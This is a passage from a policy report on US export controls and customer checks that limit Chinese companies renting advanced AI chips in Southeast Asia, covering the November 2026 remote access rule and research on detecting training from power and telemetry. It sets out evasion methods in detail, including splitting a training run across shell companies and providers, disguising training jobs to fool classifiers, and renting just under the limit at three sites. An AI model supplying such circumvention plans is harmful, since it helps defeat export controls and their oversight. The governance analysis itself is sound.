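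The trade ministry filled part of the gap the next month by requiring permits for American AI chips. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the requirements cover export, transit and transshipment (the transfer of goods between ships or planes on the way to another country). They target servers that leave Malaysia, so a Chinese tenant whose servers stay in Johor doesn't need a permit, and neither does an engineer who carries data in a suitcase.

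On 12 November 2026, reporters asked Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, about Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. He said he could not see which law would apply if the company bought GPUs to use in its own data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Malaysia has since begun checking what the subsidiary did with its chips.

On the same day, Johari announced a plan for a law that would make data centres report their locations, operators, electricity use and the number of GPUs they import that are under US export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* adds that they would have to name their largest cloud customers, which is the requirement most relevant to renting. The government doesn't expect to put a bill to parliament until 2027.

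Comparing GPU imports with electricity use could expose a data centre that bought thousands of chips and then shipped them to China. But the comparison is imprecise, because chips draw less power when they are less busy. Suppose an operator imports 10,000 of Nvidia's B200s, rated at 1,000 watts each. The chips in its data centre would draw 7 megawatts whether all 10,000 ran at 70 per cent of that rating or the operator sent 3,000 to China and ran the rest at full power. Cooling and other equipment add more uncertainty, and some chips sit in boxes for months before anyone installs them. As Tom's Hardware points out, a reliable count would require inspecting the chips or tracking each one.

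Even a perfect count wouldn't identify the users. Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research, told The Jakarta Post that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients and had never had to disclose who they were. Some operators may not know who the users are. Under colocation, a landlord supplies the building, power and cooling, while a tenant installs its own servers and can rent them to others. The landlord can therefore know how much electricity the servers use without knowing who uses them.

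The Malaysian government knew even less than the operators. In late November the trade ministry still had no details of the operators' customers in China. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that on 1 December Johari asked Washington for a list of companies that import Nvidia's AI chips, and told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips". He has also given different accounts of smuggling. According to Tom's Hardware, he acknowledged on 12 November that some companies had rented data-centre space to import GPUs and then send them abroad. Six days later, according to CNA, he said he had no evidence that any tenant had done so.

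### Whether renting defeats the controls

The argument for allowing rentals is that someone outside China keeps the chips, can see how much a customer uses them and can end access at any time. Heim and Egan therefore advised BIS to monitor large rentals through customer checks and to bar companies on the Entity List from renting, but to let other Chinese customers keep renting for now. They thought a general ban would cost American cloud companies business, move Chinese demand to countries with weaker rules and give China another reason to develop its own chips.

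Events have confirmed that access can be cut off. In the week that BIS announced the remote access rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. US authorities didn't have to find or seize any servers. The deal shows that Moonshot was looking for this kind of access, but it doesn't confirm what Kratsios said about Thailand.

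The claim that foreign providers can see what Chinese customers are doing is weaker. Heim and Egan were mainly thinking of American cloud companies, which the US government can order to keep records. In the hard-drive case, the provider was a Malaysian data centre that had asked its Chinese customer to rent through a local company. The provider knew who was using the chips but had a financial interest in not disclosing it.

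Critics of renting argue that if the controls are meant to keep China from training advanced models, who uses the chips matters much more than where they are. A model trained on 2,400 rented GPUs in Malaysia is just as good as one trained on 2,400 smuggled GPUs in Shanghai. BIS adopted this view in November 2026, when it justified its new rule as bringing the protections for remote access into line with those for shipments.

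Renting chips abroad can also free up a company's chips at home. If a Chinese company trains a model on rented chips, it can use its Chinese-made chips to run it. Heim and Egan warned in 2023 of a similar approach, in which Chinese developers might send many small jobs abroad to free up their own chips for training. They suggested that the Commerce Department collect figures every six months on how much capacity US providers were renting to each region.

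The Straits Times reported in December 2026 that the new US restrictions had largely cut Chinese AI companies off from newer and more powerful chips. Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor, described the industry's mood as "worried". If the report is accurate, rented chips had been supplying much of the capability that the controls were meant to deny, and the United States could have cut off that supply earlier.

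How much the delay mattered depends on what Chinese companies had already trained. Heim and Egan accepted that BIS might have to restrict more customers later. They expected American developers to build each new generation of models first, so the government would learn of any dangers in time to act. But a customer that loses access to chips keeps the models it has already trained. In July 2026, four months before the rule, Moonshot unveiled K3 and claimed that it performed nearly as well as Anthropic's Fable. K3 is an open-weight model, meaning others can download its weights, so even if Moonshot trained it on rented chips, ending the rental would not have removed it from circulation.

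## Customer checks by cloud providers

The Malaysian data centre in the hard-drive case knew that its customer was a Chinese AI developer but had no duty to tell anyone. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would create such a duty. Researchers and the US Commerce Department have drafted KYC rules for companies that rent out AI chips, modelled on the checks that banks do.

### The 2023 proposal

Under Egan and Heim's proposal, a provider would add up the operations that each customer's chips perform, and run the full checks only on customers whose total reaches a threshold. Nearly all customers would fall below it. They suggested starting at the amount of compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so any company above the threshold could afford to comply. The government would review the threshold regularly. It might lower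 it as developers learned to train equally capable models with less compute, or raise it if society got better at handling the risks.

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for large training runs. Heim and Egan supported this threshold in their comment to BIS that December. They calculated that a run of this size would need at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days, which would cost at least $350 million to rent.

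That is far more than some real cases involved. The unnamed developer in Malaysia was renting about 2,400 chips. If they were H100s, they would have taken more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so a provider using this threshold would never have had to check the developer.

The provider would receive warnings as a customer approached the threshold, for example at 50 and 80 per cent of it. If the provider hadn't finished its checks by the time the customer reached the threshold, it would have to cut the customer off.

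The checks resemble those a bank makes on its customers. The customer would supply proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and the names of its directors and board members. For key staff and every beneficial owner, it would also supply a date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity document number. The provider would check these details against government registries. It would also ask what the compute was for and, if the customer planned to sublet it, check who the subtenants were.

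The three Malaysian directors in the hard-drive case would have passed the nationality check. The question about beneficial owners would have been harder to answer, because it would have required naming the people who owned or controlled the company's offshore parent.

The government would also define high-risk profiles, and providers would report any customer that matched one. Providers could check some signs with a search, such as whether the customer is on the Entity List or a sanctions list. Others call for judgement, such as a board with close ties to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, or a request for much more compute than the best current models need. The signs would also include logins from a country of concern and large data flows to or from it. Monitoring data flows would not have detected the training data that the engineers carried to Malaysia on 60 hard drives.

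A match would lead to a report but not automatically to a refusal, except for companies on the Entity List. But Egan and Heim wanted the government to be able to order a provider to pause or end service to anyone who broke the scheme's rules. Providers would keep records of whom they had served and whom they had turned away. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. It would rely on spot checks, fines and perhaps rewards for whistleblowers, because a regulator can't easily tell from outside that a provider has skipped a check.

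### The Commerce Department's version

The department published its own proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January 2024. The proposal combined two executive orders with different aims. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers, launching attacks from them and then switching to other servers. The second, signed by President Biden, addressed the training of large AI models.

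Because of the first order, the proposal covered far more than AI. It applied to almost any rental of processing, storage or networks, including free trials, and required identity checks however small the rental. Each US provider would write its own customer identification programme, but would have to collect at least every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, internet addresses and source of payment. It would then verify the identity of foreign customers and their foreign beneficial owners, using the usual test of substantial control or a 25 per cent stake. The department left out identity-document numbers, which Egan and Heim had wanted, because it thought they would be too burdensome to check.

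Providers could choose how to verify a customer, but they had to decide in advance what to do when verification failed. They could, for instance, refuse to open the account, or monitor it more closely while they kept trying to verify the customer.

Resellers got special attention because they can hide the real user from the company that owns the machines. An American reseller counted as a provider and had the same duties, but it could adopt the programme of the company whose capacity it sold. American providers also had to make sure that their foreign resellers had a programme.

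Under the rules on training, a provider would notify the department when it knew that a deal with a foreign customer could allow the customer to train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. "Knew" had much the same broad meaning as in the EAR. Foreign resellers would send the same reports to the provider, and Biden's order required the provider to stop any reseller that failed to report from selling its services.

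The text didn't say how big a model had to be to count as "large". Commerce would publish the technical conditions later and update them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned clients that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model, whether or not anyone meant to use it for hacking.

The proposal had a large gap for Chinese customers renting compute in Southeast Asia. It covered services that Americans owned or that ran on US soil, and it expressly excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. A Malaysian company that bought its own Nvidia servers and rented them out would have had no obligations to Commerce. The department also needed evidence of malicious cyber activity to block a customer or a whole country. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found no explicit authority to make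 a provider stop a foreign customer that was training a model it might misuse later.

Industry raised most of its objections before Commerce drafted the rules. Commerce received 21 comments on an earlier notice in September 2021. Some argued that capable hackers would get past any identity check. Most expected the rules to be a burden, and several warned that blocking accounts would send foreign customers to foreign clouds. Companies also asked Commerce to exempt providers with good security practices. Other commenters thought this would defeat the purpose of the rules, but Commerce included the exemptions. In 2023, the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the president, raised similar objections to the plan to check all foreign customers.

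Comments on the 2024 text closed on 29 April, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Executive Order 14110 was rescinded in January 2025, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). The rescission removed the legal basis for the training reports and foreign resellers' duties, but not for the identity checks, which rest on a 2021 order. The US government used export law instead when it limited Chinese renting of cloud compute in November 2026.

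### What a provider can see

Any such scheme works only if a provider can measure what a customer does without reading the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues sorted the available information by how easily a provider can get it and how easily a customer can fake it.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, card number, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
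| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Almost impossible |
| Cluster readings | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, by changing the program, probably at a cost in speed |
| Server readings | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | Partly, in the same way |
| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | No | – |

The last row is empty because providers promise not to look at customers' work, and some sell "confidential computing", in which the hardware shields the work even from the machine's owner. The readings in the middle rows are more promising. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that many already collected and studied such readings to improve their services.

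Two methods use these signals. Compute accounting estimates how much a customer has used:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, and a provider that can't measure it can assume a typical figure. Under Heim and Egan's assumptions, a customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days uses about 1 per cent of the 10²⁶ threshold. This total is only an upper limit on the size of any one training run, because the customer may have trained several models, or trained none and used the chips to run an existing model for the public.

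Workload classification is meant to settle that second point, partly from network traffic. According to Heim and Egan, the chips in a training cluster exchange updates with each other at regular intervals and send little data outside the cluster. A company that serves a finished model to the public sends a steady stream of short answers to many internet addresses, and its traffic may dip at night.

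Heim and colleagues suggest a process in which a provider first lists the hardware it offers that could train a leading model, which may be a short list. The provider records readings from known jobs on that hardware and uses them to write rules or train a classifier. Customers who rent the hardware then declare what they intend to do with it. Software compares each declaration with readings from the customer's job, and staff follow up when the two don't match or the result is unclear.

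The early evidence was encouraging but limited. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that used data from an MIT supercomputer to distinguish AI jobs of ten different designs with 95 per cent accuracy. They thought a 5 per cent error rate might still be too high for a provider that has to report customers to a regulator. Researchers had also mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, whereas real customers' jobs are more varied.

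### Experiments on telling training from inference

Training and inference differ in how they use computation and power. Both run the model forwards to get an answer, but training then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust the weights. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. In training, many chips also reach peak power use at the same time. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3 per cent of the power capacity spare, compared with about 21 per cent for inference.

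Rahman and Tajdari tested how well a classifier can identify training jobs from readings that Nvidia chips already supply. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, and recorded nine measurements every second, including power, temperature and memory use. The classifier was a random forest, in which 400 decision trees vote on the answer. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It recognised 98.9 per cent of the training jobs and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others. Five seconds of readings gave almost the same accuracy as thirty.

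They then tried to fool the classifier by disguising training jobs. Over five rounds they devised 20 families of disguise, and retrained the classifier after each round. A real evader might use a trick nobody has catalogued, so they also tested the classifier on each family after leaving that family out of its training data. Average accuracy was 95.2 per cent against disguises someone could devise without studying the classifier, and 92.2 per cent when disguises designed by examining it were included. The detection rate was below 90 per cent for five of the 20 families, and the classifier did far worse against the hardest disguises.

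None of these jobs used more than eight GPUs, whereas a run at the threshold would use tens of thousands. Larger jobs may be easier to detect, since the classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of those that ran on several GPUs, but even these were far smaller than a job on a full cluster. The readings also pass through software that the machine's owner controls. A data centre that wants to hide a customer can therefore alter them unless the chip itself protects them, and Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on that protection when the owner is the suspect. A tenant can't alter the readings if the provider's own systems are secure.

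Measuring a chip's electrical current with an external probe avoids relying on the owner's software. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) measured the current drawn by a single H200, using a probe that took ten million readings a second. The 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. The classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.955. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip was updating the model's weights.

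Putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking in a building with tens of thousands of them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) instead considers a single meter for the whole site. It models the site's load as one dominant training run on top of many smaller ones, and compares this with the load when inference replaces the main run. The smaller runs make detection difficult because their power use also fluctuates rhythmically, in the same frequency range as the main run's.

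The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. Developers increasingly improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer after training, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to tell apart as their designs converge. A threshold that counts only training would then leave out a growing part of what makes a model capable.

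### One training run split four ways

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, 20 per cent over the threshold. Based on Heim and Egan's figures, it needs to rent 48,000 H100s for 72 days, at a cost of about $415 million. It splits the rental among three providers and opens two accounts at Provider A in the names of different companies.

| Renter | Provider | Chips | Rent | Share of threshold after 72 days |
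|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | A | 8,000 | $69 million | 20% |
| Company 2 | A | 8,000 | $69 million | 20% |
| Company 3 | B | 16,000 | $138 million | 40% |
| Company 4 | C | 16,000 | $138 million | 40% |
| Total | | 48,000 | $415 million | 120% |

No renter reaches the first warning at 50 per cent, let alone the threshold. Provider A ought to notice that two of its customers are the same, perhaps because one bank account pays both bills. But their combined share is only 40 per cent, so A has no reason to act.

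These customers are still very visible to providers. According to Heim and Egan, anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips in 2023 usually had to negotiate with the provider, and each of these companies is renting at least 15 times that many. The sales staff know these customers well but have no duty to ask who owns them.

A pooled register would add up each beneficial owner's use across all providers. It would show the four companies as one customer at 120 per cent if they named their real owner, but as four unrelated customers if each named a different person. An investigator would then have to look for other links, such as rentals that start and stop on the same days or money that comes from one source. Network traffic could also reveal the arrangement. A training cluster normally communicates little with the outside, but these four would have to send each other large amounts of data. Heim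 and colleagues point out that the volume and timing of such traffic can show whether machines elsewhere took part in a run.

Competitors who share lists of customers may break US antitrust law. Heim and Egan suggest that providers either report to the government alone or use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. They would apply this method to customers approaching the threshold. In this example, no customer at 40 per cent of the threshold is clearly approaching it, so the matching would have to start at a lower level. It would also still require correct customer names.

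The developer could also split the run by using the providers one after another. It might rent all 48,000 chips from A for 24 days, then move the partly trained model to B and later to C. Each provider would again record 40 per cent of the threshold. To address this, Heim and colleagues propose watching the rate of use as well as the total. From the first day, A would see a customer using compute fast enough to pass the threshold in 60 days. Watching the rate helps much less when the developer uses all the providers at once, because each provider then sees only part of the total rate.

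All these checks require each provider to recognise its share of a split training run as training. Rahman and Tajdari report that Seferis and Fist argued in 2025 that splitting is detectable if providers can do this. They add that the defence fails if tenants can disguise training as something else.

Splitting a run across sites also makes it slower and more expensive, by an amount that depends mostly on how often the sites have to exchange updates. Suppose the model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, or 2 terabytes in total. A link of 100 billion bits per second needs 160 seconds to send the full set. If a training step takes 20 seconds and the sites exchange the full set after each step, the chips wait 160 seconds for every 20 seconds of work. The run would take nine times as long, and the rent would rise to about $3.7 billion.

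But the sites don't have to exchange everything after each step. If each trains alone for 100 steps before they merge their results, the chips work for 2,000 seconds between waits of 160, and the delay adds only 8 per cent, or about $33 million. The copies of the model diverge in the meantime, so the model may learn less from each hour of computing. Whether splitting is practical depends on how much less. A developer that can train well with infrequent exchanges has less need for the single large cluster that Egan and Heim were confident in 2023 developers would want.

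### Objections to the checks

The designers took the privacy objection most seriously. Customers rent machines for their most valuable work and would leave a provider that inspected it. Chip-hours and traffic volumes reveal much less, and the provider already has them. The identity checks are more intrusive because they could give the US government access to foreign executives' home addresses. The European Union's top court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, which would share some of the information with the United States. This would require the allies to have matching rules.

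False positives are a bigger problem than the accuracy figures suggest, because undeclared training is presumably rare. Suppose a provider's customers declare that 1,000 large rentals are not for training, and ten of those declarations are false. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the classifier would catch all or nearly all of the ten but would also flag about 30 honest customers, so three out of four flags would be wrong. That is tolerable if the provider responds to a flag with a phone call, but much less so if it reports the customer to the government or cuts them off in the middle of a project. The provider can set the classifier to flag fewer customers, but the classifier will then miss more of the dishonest ones. The provider can also first exclude rentals too small to matter, which leaves few customers to call.

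Small resellers have neither the staff nor the data of a large cloud company. Commerce's offer to let American resellers adopt a provider's customer-check programme would spare them the work of designing one, but someone would still have to check the customers. Egan and Heim's high threshold would avoid most of the problem, since few small firms can rent out tens of thousands of chips. Exempting small resellers altogether would let evaders avoid the checks by renting from them.

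Banks' experience offers evidence both for and against customer checks. Reporting rose after the Bank of Boston penalty, but shell companies still hamper enforcement, and US financial firms spent about $40.7 billion on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022, according to an estimate quoted by Egan and Heim. They argue that checks would cost compute providers less, because a bank has to check every customer, while a compute provider would check only the few that approach 10²⁶ operations.

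That reply holds only while the threshold stays high. With 2,400 chips, the developer in Malaysia would have reached about 5 per cent of the threshold in 60 days, so catching a run of that size would require a threshold 20 times lower. Tang and Tran's working group expected even a tenfold cut to bring in university laboratories and start-ups. The low-cost version of the scheme is therefore aimed at the largest developers, and a version that could have caught the hard-drive case would be much more like the customer checks that banks carry out.

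The objection with the most evidence is that customers will move to foreign clouds, since many Chinese companies were already renting in Southeast Asia. Heim and Egan also foresaw that American cloud companies might transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners to escape the rules. They hoped other countries would adopt similar checks, and thought tougher export controls might be justified if customers left anyway.

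Heim and colleagues describe a stronger version, in which only countries that supervise their compute providers can buy advanced chips. The United States can't easily fine a Malaysian data centre for failing to identify a tenant, but it can refuse to let the data centre buy more chips. Heim and colleagues warn that this restriction could hurt American chipmakers and works only as long as the United States and its partners make the best chips.

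## The US remote access rule of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026 the United States has used chip export controls to limit who may rent advanced chips abroad. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company that sells these chips to a data centre abroad must find out who rents capacity there. If companies from China or certain other countries rent more than a set amount, the seller needs a licence. A data centre that takes on such customers after the sale also needs a licence, even if its chips never move.

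BIS justifies the rule by citing what a customer could do with rented chips, such as train a model that helps to design weapons or break into computer networks. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, for AI, following Executive Order 14434. Because it is an interim final rule, companies must obey it while BIS collects comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

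### What needs a licence

The central provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a covered item is going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States where restricted-country companies, or others acting for them, have or will have use of more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". The restricted places are Macau and the 22 countries in Country Group D:5.

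National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists the covered items by classification number. They include advanced chips (3A090), the computers that contain them (4A090), related equipment that BIS classifies under other headings, and the software and technology for all of these. High-bandwidth memory sold separately is not covered.

No EAR licence exception applies. Sellers also can't use the usual exemption for foreign-made products with a small share of US content if they know the product is intended for the restricted use. BIS decides applications case by case, so it may still approve a data centre with large Chinese customers.

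"Knowledge" has its usual broad meaning. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS can also impose a licence requirement by telling a company that it needs a licence for particular items or customers.

### The threshold in hardware

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips. The National Law Review article converts the threshold into an equivalent amount of hardware, and the last column of the table is derived from the article's figures.

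| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed the threshold | Most units that stay below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 757 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 573 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 333 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 222 |
| GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 | 4 |
| GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 | 3 |

How much training could someone do with 758 H100s? The compute-accounting formula gives an answer. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. At 40 per cent utilisation:

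758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is roughly a tenth of the research group Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and about 2 per cent of President Biden's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The new limit is therefore low enough to affect the smaller cases. If the Malaysian data centre in the hard-drive case had rented its Chinese customer 2,400 H100s, the total would have been about 38 million TPP, more than three times the limit.

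However, the rule limits only capacity, so a customer can use the same capacity for as long as it likes. With 757 H100s, it would take a little over two years to perform as many operations as Epoch AI estimates were used to train GPT-4. The rule allows this, though a developer in a competitive market may not want to wait that long.

According to WilmerHale, BIS adds up the access that all restricted-country companies receive at a data centre, whereas the customer-check schemes that researchers proposed add up each customer's use separately. Ten Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would put the data centre over the limit, although none of them comes close to it alone. The operator has to keep a running total and may have to turn away the eighth start-up because of the access it already gives the first seven.

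WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies ship more than twice as much, 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, without a licence. The earlier figure applied to shipments and the new one applies to access, but a company that planned around the old allowance could easily exceed the new limit.

Because BIS counts access to chips regardless of how they are used, an operator doesn't have to tell training from inference. A Chinese company using 800 H100s puts the data centre over the limit whether it trains a model or only answers customers' questions. The experiments on classifying workloads are therefore less useful for this rule than for one that regulates training alone.

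### Linked sites and intermediaries

BIS adds together "linked data centers", so an operator can't stay below the limit by dividing one cloud among several buildings. BIS considers data centers linked if networks connect them "to share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". A digital connection is enough, so data centers in different countries can count as linked.

The definition fits a large cloud company, whose software moves jobs between sites automatically. It fits less clearly when two sites have the same owner but run separately. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity for restricted-country customers from the rest. An operator might do that to make its records easier to check, or to split one large total into several small ones.

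The licence requirement also covers indirect access. A customer from an unrestricted country counts as getting access "for" a restricted-country company if it trains models for that company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes this from the preamble, the explanation BIS published with the rule.

The reference to providing models could apply broadly. A Singapore developer might rent chips in Thailand, train a general-purpose model and sell access to many clients, one of them in Shenzhen. Even if that client were a small part of the developer's business, on a literal reading the data centre would be providing access for a Chinese company. Companies commenting on the rule have good reason to ask BIS how much of the developer's capacity would then count.

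### When the customer changes after the sale

A seller can only judge what it knows at the time of sale, so BIS also regulates later changes in use. If a data centre switches from a permitted use to a restricted one, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer that needs a licence. Whoever possesses or is responsible for the hardware must get the licence, even if that company had no part in importing it.

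For example, when a Beijing company took over the 200 servers in Malaysia from an American cloud company, nobody had to move a machine, and the supplier's original paperwork could have been accurate. If each server held eight H100s, together they came to about 25 million TPP. Under the new rule, the Malaysian operator would need US permission before changing the customer.

According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a seller that ships without a licence must tell the recipient that any later change to the restricted use requires BIS's authorisation, and that the recipient must follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance. Many operators may not know these rules, so the notice informs them and makes it harder for them to claim ignorance later.

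### Recommendation systems and existing customers

The licence requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses what an online shop or social media app shows each user. BIS considers them less dangerous. ByteDance is an obvious beneficiary, because TikTok depends on recommendations.

BIS's exemption covers only systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and it excludes anything that generates new content. The data centre must provide the compute only for the exempt purpose, and the seller must report the arrangement to BIS.

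GPUs that run recommendations during the day can train a language model at night. Someone therefore has to know what the chips are doing, and the TPP count doesn't show that. An operator that has promised not to read its customers' code will mostly have to rely on what they say they are running, or look for signs in power use and network traffic.

Data centres that already served restricted-country companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Applying in February will probably be too late, depending on how fast BIS processes applications. WilmerHale points out that BIS names no prohibition that these licences would lift. If nothing in the EAR forbids an existing service, the operator is in effect applying to remain eligible for more chips.

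A separate grace period let shipments already on their way on 19 November proceed under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

### Checking the customer's customers

BIS used to let sellers accept what a customer declared unless they saw a red flag or another rule required a check. Section 744.24 now requires such a check. A note to the section explains what BIS expects of a seller that wants to show it had no knowledge of a restricted use.

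Suppose a server maker wants to sell 200 servers to a Thai data centre. It first checks the data centre, as before. It must then obtain information about the data centre's checks on its own customers and be able to give that information to BIS. Those checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the customers.

If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS treats this as a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'". The server maker must then resolve the doubt before shipping. Not asking doesn't help the server maker, because it needs the answers to defend itself.

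This puts pressure on a common practice in Malaysia, where most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Under the old rules, these agreements gave operators a respectable reason not to name anyone. An operator can still refuse, but its supplier must then presume the worst. A landlord that houses other companies' servers faces the same problem even if it is willing to help, because it may not know who uses them.

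The ownership question is also broader than the licence requirement, which applies only when the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country. The suspended Affiliates Rule uses a 50 per cent threshold, whereas the note sets no minimum stake and also asks about control. BIS wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". A data centre may therefore report that a Chinese investor owns 20 per cent of a Singapore start-up, and leave the server maker to decide whether that investor controls the start-up. Holland & Knight reads the note as stretching "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership.

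The presumption is effective against a data centre that stays silent, but much less so against one that lies. A data centre like the one in the hard-drive case could send its supplier a file showing a Kuala Lumpur company with three Malaysian directors. A careful supplier would ask who owns the offshore parent, and a false answer could then be evidence against the data centre, but only if someone found out that it was false.

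### Five countries and a warning to their governments

Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever the buyer's intended use. BIS says the risk of diversion there is higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Holland & Knight also lists a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals between approved companies.

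This requirement would have affected Megaspeed more than a better search of company records would have. Whether its Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence depended on who ultimately owned the Singapore parent. Under the new rule, the subsidiary would have needed one whoever owned the parent, and BIS would have seen the orders in advance. The requirement wouldn't have applied to Hsu's purchases in Texas, which were domestic sales, or to the sale of servers inside Taiwan.

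Recipients headquartered in the United States or with an ultimate parent there are excluded, so an American cloud company can keep equipping its data centres in Johor without this licence. In return, its supplier must send BIS monthly reports on the items, their TPP, the parties and the destination. US prosecutors have described front companies in Florida and California, and such a company could try to use the exclusion, but it would then appear in those reports. The exclusion doesn't extend to section 744.24, so the licence requirement for data centres still applies if the American company rents too much capacity to Chinese customers.

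BIS also warned that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond by restricting imports from them, requiring more licences or downgrading their status in the export control system. It may put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, and Malaysia's permits cover only goods that leave or pass through the country. Both governments will want to know whether BIS regards the lack of a local prohibition as tolerance.

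The rule also covers Chinese companies that design their own chips and have foreign factories make them. Factories must presume that an advanced chip is controlled unless they can show otherwise, and BIS has left them fewer ways to show this when exports to the designer's country need a licence.

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS formally withdrew in the same document, would have controlled far more sales. BIS published it on 15 January 2025. It required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, but gave buyers that BIS considered safe ways to avoid needing one. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* lists an exception for small shipments and special authorisations for companies that wanted to build data centres abroad. Those companies would have had to meet security standards and stay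 within quotas.

Exporters would have had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS decided that month not to enforce it, which led to the confusion over sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had been shipped in the meantime.

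BIS has now deleted the worldwide licence requirement, the small-shipment exception and the data-centre authorisations. Morrison Foerster notes that two parts survive. One is an exception for companies that make and develop chips. The other extends US jurisdiction over foreign-made chips derived from US technology to every destination.

The controls on model weights are gone too. They would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including some models trained abroad. In theory, this would have stopped a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia and taking the trained weights home. But the hard-drive developer would have stayed well below the threshold, which is about 40 times what 758 H100s can do in 90 days. The controls also didn't cover open-weight models such as Moonshot's K3.

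The new rule therefore applies to fewer countries than its predecessor but involves much closer scrutiny of who uses the chips. It does not regulate trained models.

### Three small sites

Suppose a Beijing developer wants about 2,300 H100s and knows the limit. It rents 757 from each of three unconnected data centres with different owners, in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Each site provides 11,984,824 TPP, just below the limit. Together they provide almost 36 million TPP, nearly three times the limit. In 90 days they could perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4.

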